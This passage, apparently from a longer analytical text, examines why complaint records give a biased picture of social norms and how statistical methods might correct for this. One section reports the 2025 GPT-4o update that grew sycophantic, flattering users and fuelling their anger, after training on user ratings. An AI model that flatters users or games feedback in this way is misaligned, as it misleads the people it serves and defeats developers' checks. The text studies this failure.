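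The number of complaints alone can't show why people in the in-between areas complain more about noise. They may have a stricter norm, they may hold the same norm as everyone else but be readier to call the city about a neighbour from another group, or they may hear more noise. A program that counted complaints might attribute the difference to a stricter norm even if one of the other explanations were right.

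Street conditions allow a cleaner comparison, because inspectors can check a pothole whether or not anyone has complained about it. In *Bias in smart city governance* (2021), Constantine Kontokosta and Boyeong Hong compared 311 reports from Kansas City, Missouri, with a survey of residents and assessments of the streets. By both measures, low-income and minority neighbourhoods had more to report, but people there were less likely to report bad streets and nuisances, and those who did concentrated on more serious problems.

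Researchers have since found similar gaps in other cities. *Quantifying spatial under-reporting disparities in resident crowdsourcing* (Zhi Liu, Uma Bhandaram and Nikhil Garg, 2024) used more than 100,000 reports from New York and more than 900,000 from Chicago. Residents of some neighbourhoods reported problems such as fallen trees substantially faster than residents of others, and the differences were related to income and other social characteristics. The researchers estimated the delays from repeat reports of the same incident, so they didn't need a separate count of incidents.

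If residents report something as impersonal as a pothole at such different rates, they probably also complain about one another at different rates. The comparison is imperfect because a pothole is not a neighbour's breach of a norm, and people may hesitate more to report a person than a road.

Across these settings, complaints come disproportionately from people who have standing (an authority is likely to take them seriously), time to pursue a matter, and an audience that will listen. How much this misleads a program depends on whether people who complain less hold different norms. Nearly everyone objects to burglary, so unequal reporting changes the number of complaints about it but not the rule a program would infer. But if half of a neighbourhood enjoys music in the street on summer evenings and the other half calls 311 to complain, the record contains only the callers' view.

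The worst case for a program is a wrong done mainly to people who seldom complain, as with discrimination in Miller and Sarat's survey.

### Which disputes a court decides

Most disputes that reach a court settle before judgment. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), the law professor George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein proposed a model of which disputes do not settle.

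Suppose the queue-jumper shoves the woman and she sues him for $10,000. She will settle for no less than she expects to gain from a trial after paying her costs, and he will offer no more than he expects a trial to cost him in damages and fees. They go to trial only if her minimum is higher than his maximum, which happens when

P₁ − P₂ > C / J

P₁ is her estimate of the probability that she will win, and P₂ is his estimate of the same probability. C is how much more a trial would cost them together than a settlement would, and J is the amount at stake. If a trial would cost $3,000 more, her estimate has to exceed his by more than 30 percentage points.

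Disputes seldom go to trial when the evidence is clear. If a woman sues a man for shoving her and a camera filmed it, both sides will expect her to win and will settle. If it is unclear whether he shoved her or stumbled, each side can easily be too optimistic to settle. The cases that courts decide should therefore cluster near the line between winning and losing.

The size of this effect depends on how accurately the parties judge their case. Suppose their errors are independent and have the same standard deviation, and the gap must exceed 30 points for a case to go to trial. A case exactly on the line then goes to trial about 25% of the time, and a case two standard deviations from the line about 5% of the time. If the clearer cases were ten times as common among disputes, they would still account for about two-thirds of the trials. Selection therefore makes close cases more common among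 trials than among disputes, but they can still be a minority of trials.

Priest and Klein also predicted that as the share of disputes going to trial falls towards zero, plaintiffs will win about 50% of trials. The prediction assumes that both sides have the same amount at stake, judge the case equally well and settle whenever both could gain. These assumptions often fail. A railway company worried about future claims has more at stake than one injured passenger, so it may settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. Judgments would then make its conduct look more acceptable than the full set of disputes would.

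The 50% prediction has done poorly as a general rule. In 1990, Theodore Eisenberg tested it on American federal civil cases and rejected it, because plaintiffs' success rates varied widely between types of case. Steven Shavell showed in 1996 that any success rate is possible if one side knows more than the other. In the same year, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller found that departures from 50% were related to case features that break the model's assumptions, such as unequal stakes. Their result supports the broader idea that settlement filters out some kinds of case more than others.

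The filter may also be weaker than Priest and Klein supposed. In *Maybe There's No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018), Eric Helland, Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee compared settlements with judgments in New York and found the amounts so similar that selection might have been small or absent there.

Court judgments have an advantage over most records of complaint because they include defendants who won. When a court finds a stumble blameless and a shove wrongful, the program gets an example of each kind of conduct. If trials do favour close cases, these examples help to locate the line between the two precisely, but they represent ordinary conduct poorly.

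Selection can also hide a change in the norm. Suppose courts become stricter about shoving. Defendants who would now lose start to settle, and the new close cases involve milder shoves. Plaintiffs could still win about as often as before. A program might miss the change if it tracked only who won, but if it also read what each defendant had done, it could notice that courts were now punishing milder shoves.

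## What if people complain for reasons other than the norm?

People sometimes complain for reasons other than minding what somebody did. The woman in the ticket queue might scold the man who pushed in because she dislikes him, because her friends are watching, or because the railway company gives vouchers to passengers who complain. Her words could be the same as if she minded his pushing in, but they would be weaker evidence of a norm.

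A complaint is weaker evidence of a norm when some people complain for other reasons. Suppose a program initially assigns a 50% probability to there being a norm against eating on trains. An honest passenger who sees someone eating objects with a probability of 0.6 if the norm exists and 0.05 if it does not. By Bayes' rule, one objection raises the probability of the norm to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.05), or 92%. Now suppose that half of the passengers have some other motive and object with a probability of 0.6 whether or not the norm exists. Without the norm, a randomly chosen passenger then objects with a probability of 0.325, the average of 0.05 and 0.6. One objection now raises the probability of the norm only to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.325), or 65%.

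To arrive at 65% instead of 92%, the program needs an estimate of how many passengers have other motives, and people seldom admit such motives in a complaint. Five of these other motives are common enough to affect the result.

| Motive | Example at the station | What the complaint may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Material gain | A passenger calls a guard rude to get a voucher | The company disapproves of rude guards |
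| Rivalry | A kiosk owner reports a competitor for blocking the platform | The station forbids blocking the platform |
| Reputation | A woman posts about a queue-jumper to look principled | She expects her readers to dislike queue-jumping |
| Group loyalty | A football fan condemns a rival fan for pushing in, but not a fellow supporter | Both sets of fans recognise the rule |
| Fear of seeming lax | A new guard scolds someone for eating because his colleagues would | He thinks his colleagues want the rule enforced |

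The last column suggests that the example may be too pessimistic. The kiosk owner wants his competitor closed, so he will accuse him of something the station forbids, not of wearing a green hat. Even if the accusation is false, a program could learn a real rule from it. It would learn less about how often people break the rule, and it could be quite wrong about the competitor. The assumption that people object whether or not a norm exists fits better when they want to create a norm or are mistaken about what others want.

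### When punishing pays

Payment is the easiest of these motives to study, because an experimenter can add or remove it. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025) used a game in which one player received $20 and either kept it all or gave half to a second player. A third player could then take money from the first. In an experiment with 668 participants, the third player earned a five-cent bonus for each punishment in some rounds and no bonus in others.

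Unpaid punishers acted against 51% of the players who kept everything and 8% of those who shared. Paid punishers acted against 72% and 23%. Payment therefore produced more deserved punishments but made each punishment weaker evidence of selfishness. An observer who started with even odds and saw only that an unpaid punisher had acted should be 86% confident that the target had been selfish. With a paid punisher, that falls to 76%. Decisions not to punish became more informative, because someone who turns down a bonus probably saw nothing wrong, but complaint records don't include those decisions.

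Players shared less often when they faced paid punishers, even in the first such round, before anyone had punished them. In another experiment, a computer punished every selfish choice and no fair ones for eight rounds. Sharing increased, but players who believed their punisher was paid still shared less than the others, and the gap did not close. Alam and Rai conclude that payment obscures both the punisher's motives and the norm. Players may instead have feared that a paid punisher would fine them for sharing. Payment no longer reduced sharing when the rules allowed punishment only for selfish choices, but that change would have removed any such fear as well as making the norm clearer, so the result fits either explanation.

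People did not foresee this. In a further experiment, 399 participants in the second player's position chose what kind of punisher to have, with instructions to earn as much as possible. The most popular choice, at 42.5%, was a paid punisher. Choosing punishers who were paid and could punish severely cost participants about 20% of their earnings compared with having no punisher. A developer who paid people to report breaches in the hope of getting more data could make a similar mistake.

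### Complaining to look good

People can also benefit from complaining even when nobody pays them. In *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016) ask why anyone would give something up to punish a wrong done to somebody else. They answer that doing so makes the punisher look trustworthy.

In their model, an observer has to decide whether to deal with a stranger, who may be trustworthy or exploitative. Punishing is cheap for some strangers and expensive for others. It is more often cheap for trustworthy people, for example because the victims they stand up for may return the favour. If people punish only when it is cheap, an observer gains by dealing with a punisher when

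P(cheap | trustworthy) / P(cheap | exploitative) > c / b

Here b is the probability that a stranger is trustworthy times the gain from dealing with one who is, and c is the probability that a stranger is exploitative times the loss. Suppose punishing is easy for 40% of trustworthy people and 10% of exploitative ones, and c is twice b. The left side is 4 and the right side is 2, so the observer should deal with punishers. Punishing can then be worthwhile just for the reputation it brings.

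Jordan and colleagues tested this online. In one condition, with 397 pairs, the first participant could pay to punish a stranger who had refused to share money, and 41% did. The second participant learned of this choice and decided how much money to entrust to the first. Punishers received 16 percentage points more than non-punishers, and this trust was justified, because they later returned 8 points more.

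In another condition, with 393 pairs, the first participant also had a chance to share money with someone. With that option, only 30% punished. Punishers received just 4 points more than non-punishers, after controlling for sharing, and they did not return more. Sharing was a much better signal, increasing trust by 37 points.

Refusing to share was presumably just as wrong in both conditions, yet the rate of punishment fell by about a quarter because people had a better way to look good. A count of complaints therefore depends partly on what else people can do to impress an audience. This may be one reason people complain so much online, where someone's followers can read her post about a queue-jumper but did not see her give up her seat on the train home.

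Later work suggests that punishment is an even weaker signal. *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners* reports that people spent more on punishing when they would be observed, but that observation increased helping by more. Observers' preference for dealing with people who had helped was also stronger than their preference for dealing with people who had punished. One reason may be that punishment is ambiguous. *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers* explains that people may punish to show that they are formidable and deter others from crossing them.

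A complaint made to improve one's reputation can still be good evidence of a norm. Condemning selfishness impresses only people who dislike selfishness, so someone who does it for show reveals what they think their audience disapproves of, and they may know their audience well.

### Who is watching

The audience also affects whether people who are truly angry speak up. Rotman, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Moral Outrage*, asked participants to choose tweets that offended them, their friends, both or neither, and to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to condemn each one online. The average ratings were 4.54 for tweets that offended both, 3.84 for those that offended only the participant, 2.68 for those that offended only their friends, and 2.47 for those that offended neither.

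Participants' own offence therefore made a difference of 1.4 to 1.9 points, and their friends' offence 0.2 to 0.7. Few people wanted to condemn something just to please their friends, which is encouraging for a program that learns from public condemnation. Rotman and colleagues also seem to go too far in calling a like-minded audience "critical", since people who expected to be alone in their anger were still fairly willing to express it.

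Group loyalty had a clearer effect in another of their studies, from October 2016. In it, 220 Americans who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump read an article that attributed an insult about people on welfare to one of the two candidates. The insult was the same whichever candidate was named. Participants then said how likely they were to send that candidate a critical tweet. When the tweet would be public, the rival's supporters were more willing to send it than the candidate's own supporters, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance for the article about Trump. There was no clear partisan difference when only the candidate would see the tweet.

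A program that read only the public tweets might conclude that each party allows its own politicians to insult the poor. The private messages would be better evidence of the norm. Complaints to authorities are usually private too, so loyalty may distort them less, though rivals can still misuse them.

All of these ratings measure intentions, which may not predict what people do. In a final study, Rotman and colleagues showed some participants an offensive tweet from the McDonald's account and others a harmless one, then let everyone choose a $25 gift certificate from one of four restaurants. Participants who were more willing to condemn the tweet they had seen were only slightly more likely to avoid McDonald's (a correlation of 0.13, not statistically significant).

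### Are online firestorms sincere?

An online firestorm is a sudden wave of criticism and insults against a person, company or institution. Rost, Stahel and Frey (2016) argue in *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* that participants are mostly enforcing norms they believe in, contrary to the common assumption that they join in because they can hide behind a screen name. People usually leave enforcement to others because they benefit from it even if they don't take part. But criticism on social media takes so little effort that many of them join in.

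Rost and colleagues studied 532,197 comments on 1,612 petitions from the German site openPetition, posted between 2010 and 2013. To measure aggression, they counted words from a list of 1,481 insults, swearwords and expressions of disgust. About 21% of comments contained at least one. They contrast this with an earlier finding that at most 4% of bystanders insult or shout at someone who breaks a norm in person. That comparison is unfair, because the bystanders happened to be present, while the commenters had already chosen to support a petition and write about it.

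Only 29.2% of commenters hid their names from the public, and those who gave their names were slightly more aggressive. The difference was greater on controversial petitions, on petitions about matters the news media had called scandals, and among commenters who used words such as "unfair". Rost and colleagues conclude that people who think they are defending a principle see no reason to hide their names.

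This is good evidence against anonymity as the main cause of aggression on this site, but it does not show that the commenters were sincere. Someone who wants to impress others has to use their name, and Rost and colleagues list recognition among the benefits of doing so. People who are only pretending to care about fairness can also call something "unfair". Even commenters who hid their names from the public had given them to the site, which probably kept most fake accounts out. Rost and colleagues acknowledge that on platforms without that requirement, it is hard to tell public opinion from bots and paid commenters.

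### Enforcing a rule that you reject

Some people criticise others for breaking a rule they privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, call this *false enforcement*. They suggest that people who comply only because of social pressure worry that others will notice, so they criticise rule-breakers to seem sincere.

In their first study, 52 students each tasted three cups of non-alcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. Before giving their own ratings, each student saw ratings from four other tasters, who were simulated by a computer program. These ratings put A far above B, and B below C. A little over half of the students then rated B below A. Finally, a fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same rating, and the students graded everyone's ability as a taster.

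Students who had gone along with the majority gave the dissenter lower grades than the other tasters when the grades were public, but higher ones when the grades were private. Students who had not gone along with the majority preferred the dissenter either way.

The second study replaced the wine with a deliberately meaningless academic text, supposedly by a Harvard professor. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 out of 4. Those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise again marked the lone critic down in public, but in private they graded the critic about the same as everyone else.

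Observers mistook this kind of criticism for a sign of sincerity. In the third study, 45 students read about someone who had praised the text in a group discussion, and guessed how favorably that person had written about it in an earlier confidential questionnaire. The average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the text a low grade, and 6.31 if not. A program that learned to detect sincerity from readers' judgements would probably make the same mistake. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, Kim and Zuckerman Sivan infer from this argument that people will keep enforcing a norm as long as their group has insecure members with a reason to look committed.

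Whole groups could keep enforcing a norm that few of their members believe in. Centola, Willer and Macy (2005) simulated a population in which a very small share of people believed in a norm. Under some conditions, nearly everyone else began to comply and to pressure others to do the same, without coming to believe in it. The researchers were surprised to find that the norm collapsed when the simulated people could come to believe in it.

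A program that read only what such a population said in public would find almost unanimous support for the norm. It would correctly infer that people enforce the rule but mistake this for approval. More complaints would not correct the error, because they would come from the same pressure.

The experiments were small and concerned wine and prose, so their results may not carry over to moral norms. Willer and colleagues inferred the students' beliefs from their private grades rather than asking them directly. Participants lost nothing by criticising the dissenter, and Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to be rarer when critics have something to lose. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated tasters praised the wine containing vinegar, and the participants refused to agree. False enforcement may therefore require some doubt about the right answer, which would make it more likely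 for a dress code than for a rule against hitting people.

### Eleven people, hundreds of complaints

A sincere complainant can still mislead a program by complaining very often. The Washington Post's *Just 11 people filed most U.S. school book challenges last year* (2023) describes an analysis of formal requests to remove books from American schools in the 2021–22 school year. The newspaper asked 153 school districts for copies. According to The Week's *Florida school restricts Amanda Gorman's Biden inauguration poem after getting 1 complaint*, the analysis covered 1,065 challenges, and 11 people filed 60% of them. One man filed 92.

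Those 11 people filed about 640 of the 1,065 challenges. Even if every other challenge came from a different person, there were no more than about 440 complainants in all, and the 11 made up 2.5% of them or slightly more. A program that counted challenges would give those 11 people more weight than all the other complainants combined, and no weight to the parents who were content with the library.

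Frequent objectors may well be sincere. The Washington Post's *She challenges one school book a week. She says she'll never stop* (2023) profiles one whose challenges run to 434 pages and mostly concern sexual content. A program would learn a lot from her challenges about where she draws the line, but almost nothing about how many people agree with her.

The example of eating on trains shows why repetition adds so little. Suppose again that half the passengers consistently object for reasons of their own. The program receives several complaints, each about a different occasion.

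| Number of complaints | Belief in the norm if each comes from a different person | Belief in the norm if all come from one person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | 77% | 67% |
| 5 | 96% | 67% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 67% |

As with repeated punishments by one authority, further complaints from one passenger mostly show that this passenger complains a lot, so belief in the norm never exceeds two-thirds. Complaints from different people are stronger evidence because each additional person makes it less likely that all of them have other motives.

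That calculation assumes that people decide independently, but members of an organised campaign do not. The American Library Association (2026), which opposes the removals, reports that pressure groups, government officials and other decision-makers initiated 92% of book challenges in 2025, up from 72% in 2024. Individual parents initiated less than 3%. The association's *Censorship by the Numbers* (2026) counts 4,235 different titles challenged that year, five short of the record. If ten members of a group each send a complaint the group drafted, the program receives ten complaints that reflect a single decision to object.

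Counting names can also understate support. The Week notes that some people in the 2021–22 analysis filed challenges on behalf of a larger group, usually Moms for Liberty. One name may therefore represent many people who agree, and the file does not show how many.

An institution's response can make one complaint look like two pieces of evidence. The Florida school in The Week's headline restricted Gorman's poem after a single complaint. A program that read both the complaint and the school's decision might conclude that a parent and an authority had independently disapproved of the poem, although the school acted only because of the complaint.

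### When complaints change what a machine does

A machine that adjusts to complaints gives people a new reason to complain. Suppose a digital assistant advises a million passengers on how to behave on trains, and its developer updates it every night using the latest complaints. A café owner at the station wants passengers to eat in his café before they board. He used to gain nothing by complaining about people who eat on trains, but now a few dozen complaints might lead the assistant to tell a million people that eating on trains is rude.

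As more people realise this, each complaint becomes weaker evidence. One objection raises the program's belief in the norm from 50% to 85% if 10% of passengers have other motives, but only to 52% if 90% do. A developer who had estimated the share of such passengers from complaints made before the assistant existed would keep giving each complaint too much weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it.

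Sincere people also gain a reason to exaggerate. The assistant might set a volume limit for music by averaging the limits that 11 neighbours ask for, on a scale from 0 to 100. If ten want 70 and one wants 50, honest answers produce a limit of about 68. If the one who wants 50 asks for 0, the limit falls to about 64, which is closer to what she wants. The others can then ask for 100 to cancel this out, and soon nobody's answer reveals what they want. A program that weighs complaints by how angry they sound would likewise encourage people to sound angrier than they are.

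The new incentive could also improve the record. Some people keep quiet because they doubt that a complaint would achieve anything, and they may speak up once complaints have visible effects. The record could therefore become more representative and more manipulated at the same time, and a rise in the number of complaints would not show which change was larger.

Feedback can mislead a machine even when nobody is trying to manipulate the machine. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.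 The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This case concerns approval more than complaint, and OpenAI did not blame the ratings alone. It still considers them useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* that including thumbs-up data at all is risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

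Before the release, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But most of the formal evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the users' response. The user trial could not have exposed the problem, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. A developer who trained an assistant on complaints and then checked whether complaints had fallen would repeat this mistake, since the assistant could pass by giving way to whoever complained most.

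## Can the biases be corrected?

Collecting more complaints does not correct a skewed record, because the new complaints are usually skewed in the same way. A developer can instead write an *observation model*, an explicit account of how likely an act is to enter the record, given the norm and the circumstances. The program then uses this model to infer the norm from the complaints. Cranefield and colleagues gave their program a simple observation model that specified how often people notice a breach and how often they then sanction it. They could choose those rates because they had built the simulation. For real complaints, somebody has to estimate them, and most of the methods for doing so come from research on fallen trees, song ratings and simulated robots rather than moral norms.

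### Four steps from an act to a complaint

Before a queue-jumper appears in a complaint file, he has to push in, somebody has to notice, that person has to mind, and they have to say so. In symbols,

P(complaint) = P(act) × P(noticed | act) × P(minded | noticed) × P(voiced | minded)

where the bar means "given". In the earlier example of three norms at a station, people pushed in on 10% of 10,000 occasions and somebody reported 20% of these breaches, which produced 200 complaints. That 20% might be made up as follows.

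| Step | Invented value | Can the record alone supply it? | Outside evidence that could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody pushes in | 10% | Sometimes, if several people report the same incident | A camera or an observer |
| Somebody notices | 80% | Only combined with the next two steps | Interviews with onlookers |
| They mind | 50% | Only combined with the steps on either side | A survey |
| They complain | 50% | Only combined with the previous two steps | Interviews, matched to the complaint file |

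Only the third step, whether people who notice the act mind it, concerns the norm. If everybody who noticed minded but only a quarter of them complained, the file would still hold 200 complaints, although twice as many people would object to pushing in. A full model also has to allow for people who complain without minding, such as the passenger who wants a voucher.

### Estimating what nobody reported

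A record can reveal something about its own gaps when several people report the same incident. Suppose that strangers report queue-jumpers independently, and that the number of reports per incident follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean *m*. Then

share of incidents that nobody reports = e^(−m)

average number of reports per reported incident = m / (1 − e^(−m))

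If *m* is 0.5, 61% of incidents go unreported, and the rest average 1.27 reports each. A researcher can work backwards from that average to *m*. If a file contains 1,270 reports of 1,000 separate incidents, the average is 1.27, so *m* must be 0.5. The 1,000 incidents are therefore about 39% of the total, and roughly 1,540 others went unreported.

In their comparison of neighbourhoods in New York and Chicago, Liu, Bhandaram and Garg used a more refined version of this idea. They prove that without duplicate reports, nobody can tell a street with few problems from a street whose residents seldom report them. A fallen tree stays where it is until somebody deals with it, so they measured how fast reports of it arrive. They count from the first report, which shows that the problem exists, until the city inspects the tree or a fixed period ends, whichever comes first. The estimated reporting rate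 is the number of further reports divided by the total time counted. If 100 trees had 100 further reports over a combined 5,000 days, the rate would be 0.02 a day, and a new problem would wait 50 days on average for its first report.

Researchers estimated that in New York, a dangerous tree in poor condition waited 2.2 days for a report in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Problems with roots, sewers or pavements, which are harder to see, waited 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. They checked the method using storms, because they knew roughly when those trees had come down.

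This could show what share of breaches draw a complaint, which complaint files normally don't record. But that share still doesn't separate noticing a breach, minding it and complaining about it, and the estimate could be wrong for several reasons.

Some queue-jumpers attract more attention than others. Suppose half of the incidents average 0.1 reports and half average 0.9. The overall mean is still 0.5, but 66% of incidents go unreported, and a researcher who assumed that all incidents were alike would estimate only 45%. Incidents that nobody would ever report are the extreme case. They leave no duplicates, so the method cannot detect them.

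Reports also have to be independent. If every reported queue-jumper also drew one copycat complaint from somebody who had read the first, the average number of complaints per reported incident would rise from 1.27 to 2.27, and the estimated share of unreported incidents would fall from 61% to 14%. If people instead kept quiet because somebody else had already complained, the estimate would be too high. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg say that their method works mainly for public problems that separate people come across, and does not easily handle private ones such as bed bugs in a flat. Harassment in an office is more like a private problem. The method might work for a queue-jumper in a crowded station, if somebody can work out which complaints are about the same man.

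Two separate records, like duplicates, can be used to estimate the total number of incidents. If the railway company has complaints about 200 incidents, a forum has posts about 100, and 20 incidents appear in both, then the company's file contains a fifth of the forum's incidents. If it also contains a fifth of all incidents, there were 1,000. This estimate, too, assumes that being in one record doesn't make an incident more or less likely to be in the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a dataset of aviation accidents, gives no such estimate because the lists it could have been compared with were among its sources. Complaint records may instead overlap too little. Police files and employers' reports of assaults in California have very few cases in common, which might mean that both miss most assaults, or only that people who tell their employer see no need to tell the police.

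### Giving rare voices more weight

A second method, called *inverse probability weighting*, treats each record as standing for similar ones that are missing. A record that had a 20% chance of being made counts as five, which is 1 divided by 0.2.

Suppose 1,000 people use a forum and are evenly split on whether it's fine to eat on trains. If 20% of those who object and 2% of those who think it's fine each post once about it, the forum has 100 posts against eating and 10 in favour, so 91% of posts disapprove. Dividing each count by that side's posting rate gives the correct figure of 500 people on each side (100 / 0.2 and 10 / 0.02).

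The method needs those chances, and the posts alone do not supply them. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, faced the same problem with recommendations, because people mostly rate things they expected to like. They estimated the chance that somebody records a given rating with Bayes' rule:

P(recorded | rating) = P(rating | recorded) × P(recorded) / P(rating)

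The records supply both terms in the numerator. The denominator, how common each rating would be if everybody rated everything, requires a small random sample. A test on songs used more than 300,000 ratings of songs that listeners had picked themselves, plus ratings of randomly chosen songs by 5,400 listeners. 5% of the random ratings were used to estimate the chances that a rating would be recorded, and the rest to test the result. Weighting cut the average squared error of the predictions from 1.89 to 0.99. In a test on coats, there was no random sample for the estimate, so the chances were estimated from the characteristics of the shoppers and the coats. The error fell only from 1.20 to 1.09. The two tests differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a small random sample, which for norms would be a survey, makes the correction much more effective.

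Weighting becomes unreliable when the chance of being recorded is close to zero. Suppose the forum users who don't mind eating on trains post only 0.1% of the time. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 users will post, in which case the program would estimate that everybody disapproves. If one of them does post, that post counts as 1,000 people, and the estimate falls to 33%. The method is right on average about the number of people on each side, but its result depends heavily on whether a single person posts.

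Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, distinguish gaps that arise by chance from structural gaps, where some people could never have appeared in the data. Weighting can't fill a structural gap, because zero records multiplied by any weight is still zero. A complaint file has a structural gap by design, because people who don't mind eating on trains don't write to the railway company to say so.

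The usual remedy for extreme weights is to cap them or drop the records that have them. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this makes estimates more stable but also more arbitrary, since some researchers set the cut-off at 10% and others at 5%. With complaints, it would also remove or reduce the influence of people who hardly ever complain, whom the weighting was meant to represent.

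Weighting by age, sex or country is easier but fixes less. *Demographic Inference and Representative Population Estimates from Multilingual Social Media Data* (2019) estimates how likely people in each demographic group are to be on a platform. This helps if the platform has too few pensioners, but not if the pensioners who post are angrier than those who don't. According to *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025), a self-selected sample can mislead when the decision to take part is related to the answer. Most people complain because they mind what happened, so that relation is nearly certain here.

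The closest application to moral content is *Analyzing User Characteristics of Hate Speech Spreaders on Social Media* (2023), which weights hateful posts by the inverse of the probability that a user saw them. That study is about who shares such posts, not what people disapprove of.

The program can also go wrong by weighting the wrong quantity. If it divides the station's complaints by their reporting rates, it correctly counts 3,000 bags on seats, 1,000 queue-jumpers and ten assaults on staff, but these counts don't measure which breach people mind most.

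### Counting people instead of complaints

The simplest correction is to count each person once. In one recent year, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) received 26,390 complaints about aircraft noise from 6,947 people. According to the FAA's *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns*, 168 of those people sent 62% of the complaints. (That page dates the figures to 2024, but *Responding to the Nation's Aviation Noise Concerns, 2025* gives the same totals for 2025.) These 168 people averaged 97 complaints each, and everyone else averaged about 1.5. Counting each person once would reduce their share from 62% to 2.4%.

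One person sent 7,535 noise complaints about Dublin Airport in August 2024, or 243 a day (McCárthaigh, 2025, *One person submitted over 7,000 Dublin Airport noise complaints in one month*). The airport's operator attributes nine in ten complaints to "serial complainants", a description it has an interest in using. But the person lives near a main flight path and may well have heard many planes. Counting this person once removes the repetition but also discards information about how much noise they were exposed to.

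A program could remove repeat complaints from the same person, or keep some of the information in them by learning how readily each person complains. An objection from somebody who has complained about 30 of the 40 practices at a station is weak evidence against the practice, while a regular passenger's first complaint in ten years is stronger evidence. Both methods need records that show which complaints came from the same person. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg could remove repeat callers from their main New York data only because the parks department gave them anonymised caller details that the public files leave out. Neither method detects ten people sending the same drafted letter or adds the views of people who kept quiet.

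### Choosing a jury

Datasets of moral judgements usually combine everyone's answers into one label, which tends to reflect the views of whichever group supplied the most answers. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers openly choose how much each group counts, by deciding how many seats it gets on a jury. The program learns from a dataset labelled by people from different groups to predict each person's judgements separately. For a new case, it repeatedly draws people to fill the seats, predicts how each would judge the case, and averages the predictions for each jury. It then outputs the median of those averages.

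For the neighbourhood where half the residents enjoy street music and half call the city about it, a developer could give each half six jury seats, however many complaints each had sent. But the program can only seat people whose judgements are in its data. About 15 of the 137 workers behind Social-Chem-101 were not white, so a jury that reserved half its seats for non-white workers would repeatedly use the same 15 or so people. A developer couldn't assign most AITA commenters to seats, because their usernames reveal too little about them.

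*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) replaces the average with a jury vote. Each juror is a small model of one person's preferences. The jurors rank a set of possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. New jurors are easy to add, so the jury can change as a society's norms do. Freedman tested this on moral questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft, using jurors modelled on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. The jurors ranked 86% to 91% of pairs of answers as those simulated people would have.

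The voting rule mattered most when the jurors disagreed. In seven of nine cases, juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under all four rules, but juries drawn from all three centuries did so in only one of three. On gender equality, these mixed juries most often chose the sixteenth century's favourite answer under two of the rules and the twentieth century's under the other two. Freedman wrote the simulated people's values by hand, so the test shows how the method behaves, not what any real population thinks. It also shows that even when jurors are chosen fairly, the outcome can still depend on how someone decides to count their votes.

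### Treating silence as a choice

The methods so far each repair one part of the record. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a framework that could hold all of them. They wrote it for robots that have to learn what people want, and treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never mentions. Somebody who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot should infer that stopping was better than what it was about to do. The probability that a person chooses option *c* from a set *C* is

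P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

Here ψ maps each option to what would happen if the person took it, r is how good that outcome is, and the sum runs over every option in *C*. As in the model by Radkani and colleagues, β sets how reliably the person picks the best option, and the robot uses Bayes' rule to infer r from the choice. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses this model for several kinds of human feedback.

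A bystander in the ticket queue can speak up or stay silent. Suppose silence is worth 0 to her, and speaking up is worth 3 if she minds the pushing in and 0 if she doesn't, minus whatever she would lose from a confrontation. With β set to 1, the formula gives these results.

| Cost of speaking up | Chance she speaks if she minds | Chance she speaks if she doesn't | Effect of an objection on the odds that she minds | Effect of silence |
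|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 27% | × 3.3 | × 0.16 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.7% | × 18 | × 0.89 |

Silence is good evidence that someone doesn't mind if they could easily and safely have objected. When objecting is difficult or risky, silence shows almost nothing, but an objection is strong evidence that the person does mind. A doctoral student's complaint about a supervisor should therefore count for more than an anonymous comment, and the absence of such complaints should count for very little.

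The framework also changes how we should interpret a complaint. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish others relative to what they expected of them. A scolding would then show that pushing in was worse than what the woman expected the man to do, not that it was terrible. Her choice of response is also evidence. If she wrote to the railway company when she could have just frowned, she probably minded more.

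### When the model of people is wrong

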